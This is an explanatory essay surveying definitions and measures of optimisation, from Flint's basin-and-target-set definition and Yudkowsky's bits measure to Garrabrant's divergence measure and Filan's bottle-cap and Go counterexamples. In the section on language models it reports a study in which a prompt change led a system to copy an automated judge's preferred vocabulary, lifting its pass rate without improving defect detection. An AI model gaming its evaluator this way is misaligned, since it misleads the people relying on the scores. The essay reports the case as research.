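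Ngo proposed replacing the target set with a utility function and keeping the perturbations. Flint came to think that a version based on a preference ordering might be possible, but saw that it would need its own way to measure the degree of optimisation. With a target set, one can compare the set's size with that of the basin. A rock that stays wherever someone puts it then scores zero, because every state is a target state. According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, an ordering is enough to tell whether a trajectory is going up, but comparing how strongly two trajectories are optimising typically requires more, such as probabilities.

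### The objection from physics

The commenter clwainwright raises a more basic problem with the sealed chamber in *All of clwainwright's Comments + Replies*, arguing that no closed physical system satisfies Flint's definition.

A microstate specifies the position and momentum of every particle in a system. By Liouville's theorem, a result in classical mechanics, a set of microstates may change shape as the laws of physics carry each of them forward in time, but its volume stays the same. If every microstate in a basin B is in a target set T after an hour, then the set that B has turned into fits inside T, so T has at least as much volume as B.

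*The second law, maximum entropy production and Liouville's theorem* (2011) presents a version of this argument by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If an experiment reliably turns one large-scale condition into another, the final condition must include at least as many microstates as the initial one. The entropy of a condition is a constant times the logarithm of its number of microstates, so it can't fall. In clwainwright's example, a mushroom grows from spores in a closed system of soil and air. There are vastly more ways to arrange the atoms with a grown mushroom than with the nutrients still unused, even though the mushroom looks like the special outcome.

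Flint discusses entropy mainly because everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays into a uniform gas. He suggests either assuming an external power source or considering only what happens before some time T. The time limit doesn't answer clwainwright's objection, because volume is conserved from the start. The external power source comes closer, but Thomas Kwa, replying to clwainwright, added that the system also needs somewhere to put its entropy.

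In a small model of this, a marble is in one of four cups, numbered 0 to 3, and its surroundings are in one of four states with the same numbers. At each step, the marble and the surroundings swap numbers, which is reversible because a second swap undoes the first. If the surroundings start at 0, the first step moves the marble to cup 0 from any cup. The four possible starting states of the whole system become four different final states, but the marble's four possible positions become one. The surroundings now hold the number of the marble's original cup.

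The model also shows that recovery uses up a resource. If someone then moves the marble to a different cup, another swap sends it back to the cup where it originally started, which may not be cup 0. To reliably return the marble to cup 0, the system needs new surroundings in state 0. Similarly, builders who repair a wall use up food and give off heat, so they can't keep working forever in a sealed chamber.

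The ball in the valley depends on its surroundings in the same way. Suppose its acceleration is −f′(x) − γv, as in gradient descent with momentum, where f now describes the shape of the valley. Any region of possible positions and velocities then shrinks to e^(−γt) times its original area after a time t. If γ is 0.1 per second, the area halves about every seven seconds. This shrinking is consistent with Liouville's theorem because the equation leaves out the air and ground molecules that the ball heats up.

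In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C describes three ways for an agent to reduce the entropy of part of the world. It can release heat into the environment, measure the part and store the result in its own memory, or use information it already has. For example, if a marble is in one of four cups and a robot's memory already contains the cup's number, the robot can move the marble to cup 0 without increasing entropy anywhere. The move is reversible because the memory still records which cup the marble started in.

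### Choosing a coarser description

Flint's definition survives this objection if its states are coarser than microstates. We can describe the chamber by the positions of its bricks and ignore individual air molecules. A huge number of brick arrangements then lead to a small number of houses. Each house corresponds to far more microstates than each heap of bricks did, because energy stored in food and batteries has become heat.

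Physicists use coarse descriptions to explain why entropy rises. *From Time-symmetric Microscopic Dynamics to Time-asymmetric Macroscopic Behavior* (2007) gives the example of the baker's transformation, which stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and stacks the right half on top of the left. Suppose particles initially fill the left half of the square. They always occupy half of the area, but after four steps they are in eight thin horizontal strips. An observer who divides the square into an 8-by-8 grid will then find every cell half full, so at that level of detail the particles have spread out evenly. *Hamiltonian Heat Baths, Coarse-Graining and Irreversibility* (2025) similarly follows a system and its heat bath exactly but ignores the bath's detailed structure when calculating entropy. The entropy can then rise, even though reversing every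 velocity would still make the whole system run backwards.

A coarse state may not determine the next one. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) discusses multibaker maps, which are deterministic and reversible but look like a random walk to anyone who sees only the coarse state, because it leaves out the information that determines each step. In such cases, the rule can give only the probabilities of what comes next. Flint's "tends" could then reasonably mean that most of the microstates that fit the coarse description lead to the target set.

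The same chamber can therefore be an optimising system under one description and not under another. Flint goes too far in insisting that systems be described by the arrangement of their atoms, since a description can include the builders without tracking every molecule in the room.

One reader of Flint's essay noted that an analyst could make any system look like a powerful optimiser by describing it with extra dummy variables that reset to zero at every step. With enough of these variables, the basin would become enormous while the target set stayed the same size. Resetting a physical memory cell has to push information into the surroundings, which limits the trick, but there is no such limit in a purely mathematical model.

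### What natural selection maximises

Natural selection has no plan and no agent to carry one out. Altair's draft describes evolution as an optimiser without a location, because if someone destroyed all the life in any one square mile, life from elsewhere would eventually fill it again. Evolution is also compatible with the second law of thermodynamics. In a thought experiment in *Evolution and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, glucose in an isolated dish breaks down slowly by itself and much faster when bacteria consume it. A mutation that improves the bacteria's glucose transport makes them better adapted and the process more efficient, so the dish reaches maximum entropy sooner.

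The ordering that an evolving population moves up is less clear. An obvious candidate is mean fitness, the average number of offspring. If one strain of bacteria always divides 10% faster than another, it will take over, and mean fitness will rise to the faster strain's fitness.

But an organism's fitness often depends on what the others are doing. Suppose individuals meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each cooperates or defects and the payoffs are numbers of offspring. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Offspring behave as their parents did. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 3x offspring and defectors average 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors do better for every value of x. Mean fitness is 1 + 3x − x², which falls as cooperators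 become rarer.

With 90% cooperators, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 4.6, so mean fitness is 2.89. The replicator rule multiplies each type's share by its fitness and divides by the mean, so the share of cooperators in the next generation is 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84%.

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
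| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Selection acts in every generation, and it drives the population towards the mixture with the lowest mean fitness of all.

This fall in mean fitness is consistent with the biologist Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", though many biologists took the theorem to mean that mean fitness can't fall. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Fisher equated the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, which is never negative. George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher was describing only the part of the change that selection causes directly, with the environment held fixed, and that the environment in this sense includes the rest of the population. In the first generation of the example, the shift towards defectors would raise the mean from 2.89 to 3.00 if each type kept its current fitness. But both types do worse when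 there are fewer cooperators, so the mean falls to 2.82.

Alan Grafen, a biologist, looks for maximisation in organisms instead of populations. *The formal Darwinism project* (Grafen, 2007) aims to prove links between changes in gene frequencies and the idea that organisms act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness, which also counts their effects on relatives. One such link is that if all organisms already do as well as they can, selection has nothing to change. The prisoner's dilemma shows how this differs from maximising the mean. In a population of defectors, an individual gets 1 by defecting and would get 0 by cooperating, so each makes the best choice available to it even though the population as a whole does as badly as possible.

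In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent can be justified when its traits all contribute to a single overall goal. Okasha is more sceptical about treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses the best design. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant principle of maximisation. Birch recommends looking for principles that hold under particular conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a given trait evolved.

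Altair's definition allows orderings other than mean fitness. The prisoner's dilemma population moves steadily up an ordering that ranks populations by their share of defectors. This process also satisfies Flint's definition, with the all-defector population as the target set, because adding cooperators only delays the outcome. So selection can count as optimisation even when it makes every member of the population worse off.

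Some cases of selection don't fit either definition. Suppose three types play rock-paper-scissors, so that each beats one of the others and loses to the third. If wins and losses are equally large, the continuous-time version of the replicator rule takes the population round a closed loop. No ordering of states can rise all the way round, because the starting state would have to rank above itself. Changing the proportions of the three types moves the population to a different loop, where it stays. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a cycle of this general kind among Californian side-blotched lizards in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996). Males with orange throats displaced those with blue throats, yellow displaced orange, and blue displaced yellow.

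## Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky's measure combines a state ordering with a baseline distribution, because the ordering alone can't show how much a system has improved. The baseline gives the probability of each outcome without optimisation. An outcome scores highly if one at least as good would be very unlikely under the baseline.

### Counting the outcomes at least as good

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky takes the outcome that a process reached and adds up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high, including the outcome itself. If the total is P, the score in bits is

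−log₂ P

Suppose there are eight equally likely states, ranked without ties. The best has P = 1/8 and scores 3 bits. The second best has P = 2/8 and scores 2 bits, the third best scores 1.42, and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance.

When states tie, they count together. If someone wants as many heads as possible from three coin flips, the scores are as follows.

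| Heads | Baseline probability of at least this many | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) derives the same formula from random search. An agent draws points at random until one lands in a target set. If the target has probability P, the agent needs 1/P draws on average, and the paper defines search effort as proportional to the logarithm of that number. A 3-bit result therefore takes about eight random tries, and a 20-bit result takes about a million.

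As with the marble and its cups, forcing a system into one state pushes entropy into its surroundings. Yudkowsky's example is a switch that determines whether the world is saved. If nobody knows its position, forcing it into the right one is one bit of optimisation and releases at least one bit of entropy elsewhere. This is worthwhile because people care about the switch and not about the waste heat. Yudkowsky argues that optimisation would be impossible for someone whose preferences didn't distinguish between the switch and the heat.

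Altair calls Yudkowsky's score "absolute optimization" and measures a change by subtracting the starting state's score from the final state's. Going from one head to three scores 3 − 0.19 = 2.81 bits, going back scores −2.81, and staying put scores 0. In physics, power is energy per unit time, so in a draft on the optimisation toolbox Altair proposes reserving "optimization power" for bits per unit time. If the change from one head to three takes ten seconds, the average power is 0.28 bits per second.

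Some systems tend to move up an ordering whatever state they start in. For these, Altair also subtracts the average change over a sample of starting states. If runs from those states climb 2 bits on average in an hour, a run that climbs 5 bits in that hour counts as 3 bits of optimisation.

### What chance alone scores

An unoptimised system usually gets a positive absolute score. Suppose the baseline is continuous, with no ties, and we draw a state from it at random. The probability P of doing at least as well as that state is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so the average of −log₂ P is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. With eight equally likely states, the average is 1.09 bits.

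A positive score by itself is therefore no evidence of optimisation. A random state from a continuous baseline scores at least b bits with probability 2⁻ᵇ, so large scores are rarer, but they still occur by chance if one looks at enough systems. The highest score among 1,000 random states averages 10.8 bits.

Altair's relative measure removes this bias. If the earlier and later states are both random draws from the same baseline, the average change is zero, although one in sixteen such pairs still shows a gain of at least 3 bits by chance.

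Yudkowsky argues that a highly optimised event is strong evidence for an optimisation process. One reader compared this to a common misuse of p-values. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see a 10-bit outcome. Chance would produce an outcome at least this good only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimiser would never produce one this poor, so the outcome is evidence that no optimiser is present. To use the score as evidence, we also need to know how likely the outcome would be if an optimiser were present.

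### What the baseline describes

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reviews Yudkowsky's measure, and its readers debated what the baseline should be. One reader imagined a list of outcomes with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top, followed by a vast number of ways they could break. If the baseline treats every outcome on the list as equally likely, ordinary events get an enormous score. The reader concluded that the baseline has to reflect what would have happened anyway.

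Another reader, Garrett Baker, objected that a probability describes somebody's beliefs. If you learn how an agent works, its results surprise you less, so it seems they should count as less optimised. Someone who wrote an optimisation algorithm and knew exactly where it would end up would have to say that it wasn't optimising at all.

The best reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its builder believes that the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits by tidying it. The score doesn't measure the builder's uncertainty about the robot, since the builder may be certain that it will succeed. Learning more can even raise the score. If the builder had first put the chance of a tidy room without the robot at 1%, the score would have been only 6.6 bits. Instead of relying on belief, the builder could also run a controlled experiment,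 setting up the same mess with and without the robot and recording what happens.

This answers most of Baker's objection, because the result of an experiment doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. But someone still has to design the experiment, and the score depends on the design. The builder could compare the working robot with no robot, a robot that is switched off, or one whose motors run at random. A robot moving at random might knock things over, which would make a tidy room less likely and so give the working robot a higher score. The builder also has to decide how much to vary the starting conditions. If nothing varies and the room ends up untidy every time without the working robot, the baseline probability of a tidy room is zero and the score is infinite.

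Observers can choose a baseline without noticing. According to Yudkowsky, people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, since a solution that takes them no effort seems likely anyway. They are measuring improbability against human thought rather than random noise, so a program that easily outperforms a chimpanzee can still seem stupid.

Demski raised a deeper problem in 2023, using Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport. A natural baseline is a driver who turns at random. If the route has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns gets them there on time, arriving on time scores 15.8 bits.

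But the visitor doesn't believe that the friend turns at random. The visitor expects the friend to reach the airport whichever way the next turn goes. To construct the baseline, the visitor has to ignore the friend's competence but keep everything else they know about the streets, the car and the traffic, which is possible only if they already know which part of the world is the agent. Demski concluded that the measure can be used to test whether a suspected agent really is one, but not to find agents in the first place.

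### Rarity, value and effort

A score in bits measures how rare outcomes at least as good as the one achieved are, not how good they are. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion, imagines an AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than a human's but is only slightly better, so the AI would be nothing to fear. In one participant's example, half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more can add at most 0.01.

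Rarity also differs from difficulty. Another participant compared two puzzles. One gives the numbers x and z and asks for a y such that x + y = z. The other gives a logical formula and asks which of its variables should be true to give the formula the required value. Examples can be chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either puzzle, which means both solutions count for the same number of bits. Subtraction solves the arithmetic puzzle immediately, but nobody knows a method that solves every logical puzzle quickly.

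Yudkowsky accepted this limit when a reader raised a similar case, in which a climber on a single hill and a climber among many hills reach equally rare heights. The measure adds up probability and does not describe the landscape, which may be easy for one kind of search and hard for another.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, include effort directly. They compare an organism's average cost of reaching a goal with the cost of a random walk through the same set of states, under the same constraints:

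K = log₁₀(cost of random walk / cost for the organism)

A K value of 0 means no better than chance, and each unit means a tenfold gain in efficiency, equivalent to 3.32 bits. If the gains from a task's independent stages multiply to give the overall gain, the stages' K values add. Chis-Ciure and Levin use models of an amoeba following a chemical signal and a flatworm regrowing its head to estimate efficiency gains from about 200-fold to 10²¹-fold, or K values from about 2.3 to 21.

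They warn that K is "only as good as the null model", since an unfairly handicapped random walk makes the organism look more intelligent. K also doesn't solve the problem of the two puzzles, because it measures efficiency at a task regardless of how easy the task is with a suitable method. Subtraction avoids nearly all the work of guessing, so it gets a much higher K than a slow program for logical formulas, even when the puzzles have the same odds. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) also divides by resource use, defining value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource into progress towards its goal.

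### Comparing trajectories and gambles

Even with an agreed ordering of states, we may not be able to tell which of two agents optimises better. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that one agent may be ahead after an hour and the other after a day. We can't average an agent's states over the day, because ranks aren't quantities. We could compare the agents' best states, but this rewards reaching a peak once and then falling. Comparing their worst states rewards little more than avoiding decline.

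Altair replied that there is no need to combine states, because only the later one matters. If an agent values having done something in the past, its memory of doing so is part of its present state. This removes the need for averaging, but someone still has to choose the later moment.

Chance creates a further problem. Suppose one robot reaches the best state half of the time and the third best otherwise, while another reaches the second best 90% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The ordering can't determine which robot is better, because it doesn't include how much worse the third best state is than the second.

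Bits only appear to solve this, because the gaps between states come entirely from the baseline probabilities, whether or not they match how much anybody prefers one state to another. With eight equally likely states, the bold robot averages 2.21 bits and the steady robot 1.9. If there are only four states, with baseline probabilities from best to worst of 20%, 1%, 69% and 10%, the bold robot averages 1.24 bits and the steady robot 2.03. The ordering and the robots' chances of reaching each rank are the same in both cases.

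The 2024 post concludes that once bits are used to convert ranks into values, choosing the best optimiser becomes ordinary reward maximisation, which casts doubt on the usefulness of a purely ordinal approach. This is a good objection to using an ordering to compare agents that face uncertainty, but a weaker one against Altair's definition, which depends only on whether a single trajectory moved up the ordering.

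### Six conditions for a better measure

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. This requires a utility function, whose zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a sensible measure shouldn't depend on either. Wentworth also gets a quantity in bits, by translating utility maximisation into shortening a description, but it depends on the unit, because doubling every utility doubles the difference in bits between two actions.

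MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried measuring each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upwards, then calculating the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. The best provides 4/7 of the total, which gives 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome that has utility −1000 but can never happen shouldn't change this score, but the best outcome's share falls to about a third and its score rises to 1.58 bits. They describe the effect as lowering the score, but their formula raises it towards Yudkowsky's original value.

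Later in 2023 they set out six formal conditions for scoring an action by the probabilities it gives to outcomes.

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action scores zero if its expected utility equals the baseline's.
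5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If a coin toss, fair or biased, decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by their chances.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over an action's possible outcomes, meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 but fails the others. For example, with the three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, a safe action that always gets 3 scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least this good. A risky action gets 4 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The 4 scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the 0 scores 0 bits, so the average is 0.79 bits. The risky action scores higher even though its expected utility is 2, compared with 3 for the safe one.

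All six conditions together are possible to meet, but they leave very little freedom. Condition 6 means that every outcome has its own score and that an action's score is the average of these. Condition 5 means that the outcome scores rank all gambles in the same order as the utilities do. Two sets of numbers can agree on every gamble only if they differ in nothing but their zero point and unit. The outcome scores must therefore be the original utilities on a new scale. Condition 4 puts the zero at the baseline's expected utility. Conditions 2 and 3 then require a unit that changes along with the utilities, such as the gap between the best and worst outcomes:

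score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

In the example, the baseline's expected utility is 2.33, so the safe action scores 0.17 and the risky one −0.08. The scores now rank the actions correctly, but they are just expected utility in different units.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had an informal seventh condition, that a measure should be interesting and not weird, and they wanted more than a restatement of expected utility. Their impossibility result therefore depends partly on judgement. They accepted that a subtler choice of unit might be interesting, but considered the result moderately strong evidence against this.

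One reader questioned condition 5. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The robbery may still take more optimisation because it is harder to carry out. If bits are meant to measure difficulty, there is no reason to require the better-paid option to score higher.

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested a measure that does not satisfy condition 6. It is the size of the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would make expected utility at least as high as the action does. If an action tidies a room and also pointlessly rearranges the bookshelf, the rearranging adds nothing to the measure, because a smaller change would have achieved the same expected utility.

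The size of the change is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a baseline p and a new distribution q, it is

D(p‖q) = sum of p(x) · log₂(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x

This is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to record outcomes from p using a code designed for q. It is zero when p and q are the same.

Suppose there is one good and one bad outcome, and an action raises the probability of the good one from 1/8 to 1/2. Garrabrant's measure is the divergence, (1/8) · log₂(1/4) + (7/8) · log₂(7/4), or 0.46 bits. On Yudkowsky's measure, the good outcome is worth 3 bits and happens half the time, so the action averages 1.5 bits. Garrabrant's measure is negative for actions that lower expected utility, and its size is the smallest change that would restore the original expected utility. Lowering the probability from 1/2 back to 1/8 therefore scores −0.46 bits.

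The table starts from the same baseline of 1/8 and shows what happens as success becomes more certain. The last column uses the reverse divergence, D(q‖p).

| Chance of the good outcome | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure | Reversed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (unchanged) | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| 99% | 2.97 | 5.27 | 2.89 |
| 99.9% | 2.997 | 8.18 | 2.99 |
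| 100% | 3 | infinite | 3 |

Garrabrant's measure correctly gives zero when nothing changes. But when success is nearly certain, each tenfold cut in the risk of failure adds about 2.9 bits, although it hardly changes expected utility. When success is certain, the score is infinite, because the new distribution gives zero probability to failure, which has a probability of 7/8 under the baseline.

The scores for successive steps also don't add up to the score for the whole change. Going from 12.5% to 50% scores 0.46 bits and going from 50% to 90% scores 0.74, a total of 1.19, but going from 12.5% to 90% in a single step scores 2.38. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hadn't worked out how a measure should treat sequences, and considered this the most interesting direction for future work. Altair's relative measure does add up, because the score for each step is the score reached minus the score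 reached by the previous step.

### Distance from a baseline in language models

The reversed divergence is common in research on language models, where the baseline is the model before further optimisation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes a standard problem of maximising expected reward while keeping the divergence at or below a fixed limit. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/c), where r is the answer's reward and c is a constant, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1.

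The example optimiser from Cross and colleagues uses the same formula. Doubling every state's value has the same effect as doubling their "optimizing power" k, so k alone doesn't measure the amount of optimisation. The divergence doesn't have this problem. If two equally likely states are worth 0 and 1, then k = 1 moves the distribution 0.16 bits from the baseline and k = 10 moves it almost 1 bit.

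Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise a model's answers. It generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper limit of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats on how far this moves the distribution of answers (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For eight answers, the limit is 1.74 bits. On Yudkowsky's measure, the best of eight averages 3.92 bits if there are no ties, but a single random answer already averages 1.44 bits.

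*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this divergence to compare three ways of optimising a language model system: training the model, selecting among its answers and rewriting its prompt. We can't tell from the divergence alone which method is most likely to exploit a faulty scoring system, because a large change may go in a direction where the scores are accurate, while a small one may concentrate on a flaw close to the baseline.

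In one case Wahi reports, a prompt change made a system copy the vocabulary an automated judge preferred. The share of its explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. If we take the old pass rate as the baseline, the average score on Yudkowsky's measure rises by 1.2 bits under the judge's ordering. That number is correct for the judge's ordering, but the people running the system wanted the system to find defects.

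### Scoring choices instead of results

Yudkowsky's measure scores the result, so it counts luck as optimisation. He also suggested scoring a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans, so the baseline covers plans instead of outcomes. If an investor picks the plan with the highest expected utility from eight equally likely plans, the choice scores 3 bits even if the investment then loses money.

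*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also uses a system's choices. It measures how much better one can predict them by assuming that the system is optimising a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, assuming that it wants cheese improves the prediction by 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. If it always goes towards the cheese, the improvement is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

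Unlike Garrabrant's measure, this one stays finite when success is certain. Its upper limit depends on the number of options, so ten choices between left and right can give at most 10 bits. It is zero if the system's decisions can't affect utility. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always reaches it, since neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for worse-than-random performance would distinguish the two.

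A case from the 2023 discussion shows how the measure from MacDermott and colleagues differs from Yudkowsky's. One button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more on Yudkowsky's measure. On the measure from MacDermott and colleagues, reliably choosing between the two buttons is worth 1 bit, however rare or good the result.

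Other measures concern what an agent could do, even if it never does it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power in bits by how well the person could achieve many possible goals. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has 1 bit of power before choosing. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires a measure of power to detect steering rather than luck. It criticises an earlier measure called POWER, the average of the best results an agent could get under many possible reward functions. An agent that receives large rewards whatever it does has high POWER, even though it steers nothing.

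## Cases that broad definitions wrongly admit or leave out

A broad definition of optimisation can admit things that don't seem to be optimising, such as the cap on a bottle, or leave out things that plainly are, such as a person trying to win a board game. Most of the known counterexamples began as objections to one definition, and revising that definition to fix the problem often makes it misclassify a different case.

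### The bottle cap and the liver

Yudkowsky's measure is one of several definitions under which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved much better than it would be without the system, or with the system's parts scrambled at random. Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, objected to these definitions with two examples.

The first case, which Filan credits largely to Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. Suppose an open bottle in the back of a car keeps its water on one journey in a thousand, and a capped bottle keeps it every time. Measured against the open bottle, the capped bottle scores about 10 bits, almost as many as the robot that tidied a room. But the cap is just a rigid object that isn't optimising for anything, even though its designer wanted the water to stay in.

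Yudkowsky's test for inferring a mind rules out the bottle cap as an optimiser, because "a rigid disc with a thread" predicts its behaviour more briefly than any account of its supposed goals. Filan was uneasy about relying on this test because a program can pursue a goal so clumsily that its behaviour is easier to predict from its source code than from its goal, and it should still count as an optimiser.

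The second example, the liver, avoids that reply because livers are hard to describe. If someone's liver stopped working, they would soon be unable to earn money, and their bank balance would fall. If the rest of the body stays the same, hardly any change in what the liver does would raise the balance much further. By this standard, the liver is close to a perfect maximiser of income. It seems more correct to say that it breaks down toxins and makes proteins.

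One reader suggested tracing each object back to a real optimiser, since a designer made the cap and natural selection made the liver. Filan answered that this wording would also connect the Earth's crust with an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the crust. Another reader pointed out that the liver affects income only through its owner's health, so health is a better candidate for its goal. This helps, but the same argument applies to health, because the liver affects health only through the chemistry of the blood, and affects the blood only through particular reactions in its cells. Without some preference for short descriptions, we would have to conclude that the liver's goal is to do exactly what it does.

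Flint's definition excludes the cap for a different reason. The states with all the water inside the bottle are both the basin and the target set, and a drop that gets out doesn't go back in. *The ground of optimization* rejects the question of whether the liver does the optimising, comparing it to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. A person working to make money forms an optimising system together with the economy, and that system needs the liver. Flint is right that many systems have no part that does the optimising, but a good definition should still separate what the liver optimises for from what it merely contributes to. Filan thinks a liver clearly is an optimiser, because it reliably keeps conditions in the body stable, and was denying only that it optimises for income.

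Flint's way of excluding the cap can also exclude things that seem to be optimisers. One of Flint's readers imagined a very capable AI that keeps a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, but does nothing once anyone has disturbed the pieces. The basin and the target set are again the same, so under Flint's definition this AI seems no more of an optimiser than the cap. But if the state includes a hand reaching for the board, the AI does qualify, because the basin then contains states with approaching hands, and the AI turns them into states where the hands have gone away. Whether the definition leaves out this AI therefore depends on how much of the room the analyst includes in the state.

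A full bottle that stays full isn't moving up any ordering, so Altair's basic definition doesn't admit the cap either. But Altair also subtracts the average change over a sample of starting states. If bottles in the sample fall by 2 bits on average during a journey, a capped bottle that stays full scores 2 bits. Altair presents this as an advantage in the *Draft* on the optimisation toolbox, because it allows more precise discussion of bottle caps as optimisers. A reader objected that a cap isn't an optimiser because it stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change.

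### A Go player with a stronger backup

Filan later found cases where the same family of definitions errs in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy. A woman decides to shoot a man and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot if she had decided not to. She couldn't have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible, because the chip never did anything.

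In Filan's version, someone is playing Go, choosing moves that make winning more likely. The Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, unnoticed, and will take over if they play very badly or vanish. Suppose the player wins 70% of the time and Shin would win 99%. Removing the player then raises their side's chance of winning by 29 percentage points, which makes it look as if the player is optimising to lose. If the backup were only as good as the player, removing the player would change nothing, so the player would not seem to be optimising.

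An obvious fix is to remove the backup too and compare the player with an empty chair. This gives the right answer here, but someone has to decide which parts of the world to hold fixed when the player is removed. In the liver example, holding the rest of the body fixed made the liver look like an income maximiser.

Filan thinks that Flint's definition works for the Go player, at least against a weaker opponent, but it works only because it describes the whole room. If the person at the board moved at random, Shin would soon take over, and the room would tend towards a win at least as reliably. The definition therefore classifies the system correctly but doesn't show whether the player contributes anything.

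Another reply in the same discussion was that the player must have a different goal, such as winning unaided or having fun, since someone who wanted only their side to win would let Shin play. An analyst could invent a goal like this for any behaviour, so the reply also requires goals to be simple. The commenter who made it saw that it fails for mistaken agents, such as a player who doesn't know about Shin.

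The commenter's example is Alice, who has spent her life in a room with one button. She has overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she presses the button regularly. Destroying paintings is a simple goal that fits the results. To avoid concluding that this is her goal, we have to consider all the worlds Alice might be in, given her evidence. In most of them, the button does create paintings. This requires a probability for each world. If we use the same probabilities for every agent, agents who start from different beliefs will look foolish. If we use Alice's own probabilities, we first need a way to find them.

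### Orderings made to fit

Any definition that lets the analyst choose the ordering has the problem illustrated by the thirty coin flips, because the analyst can choose it after seeing what the system did. Suppose a system passes through states A, F, C and K. If the analyst ranks K first, then C, F and A, with every other state below them, the system counts as improving at every step. An analyst can construct a utility function for any series of choices in the same way.

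According to *Defining optimization*, this doesn't seriously threaten the definitions, but a good definition has to clarify what is wrong with such orderings. In a comment on *Draft introduction to optimization*, Altair calls the problem important but solved. Altair's approach uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

Once description length is counted, an ordering made to fit the outcome explains something only if the system keeps following it. Suppose a system has 1,024 equally likely states and ends up in number 617. An ordering with 617 at the top gives it 10 bits of optimisation, but picking out one state from 1,024 also takes 10 bits, so the observer has explained nothing. If nine more runs from random starting states also end at 617, the total rises to 100 bits, while the description still takes only 10.

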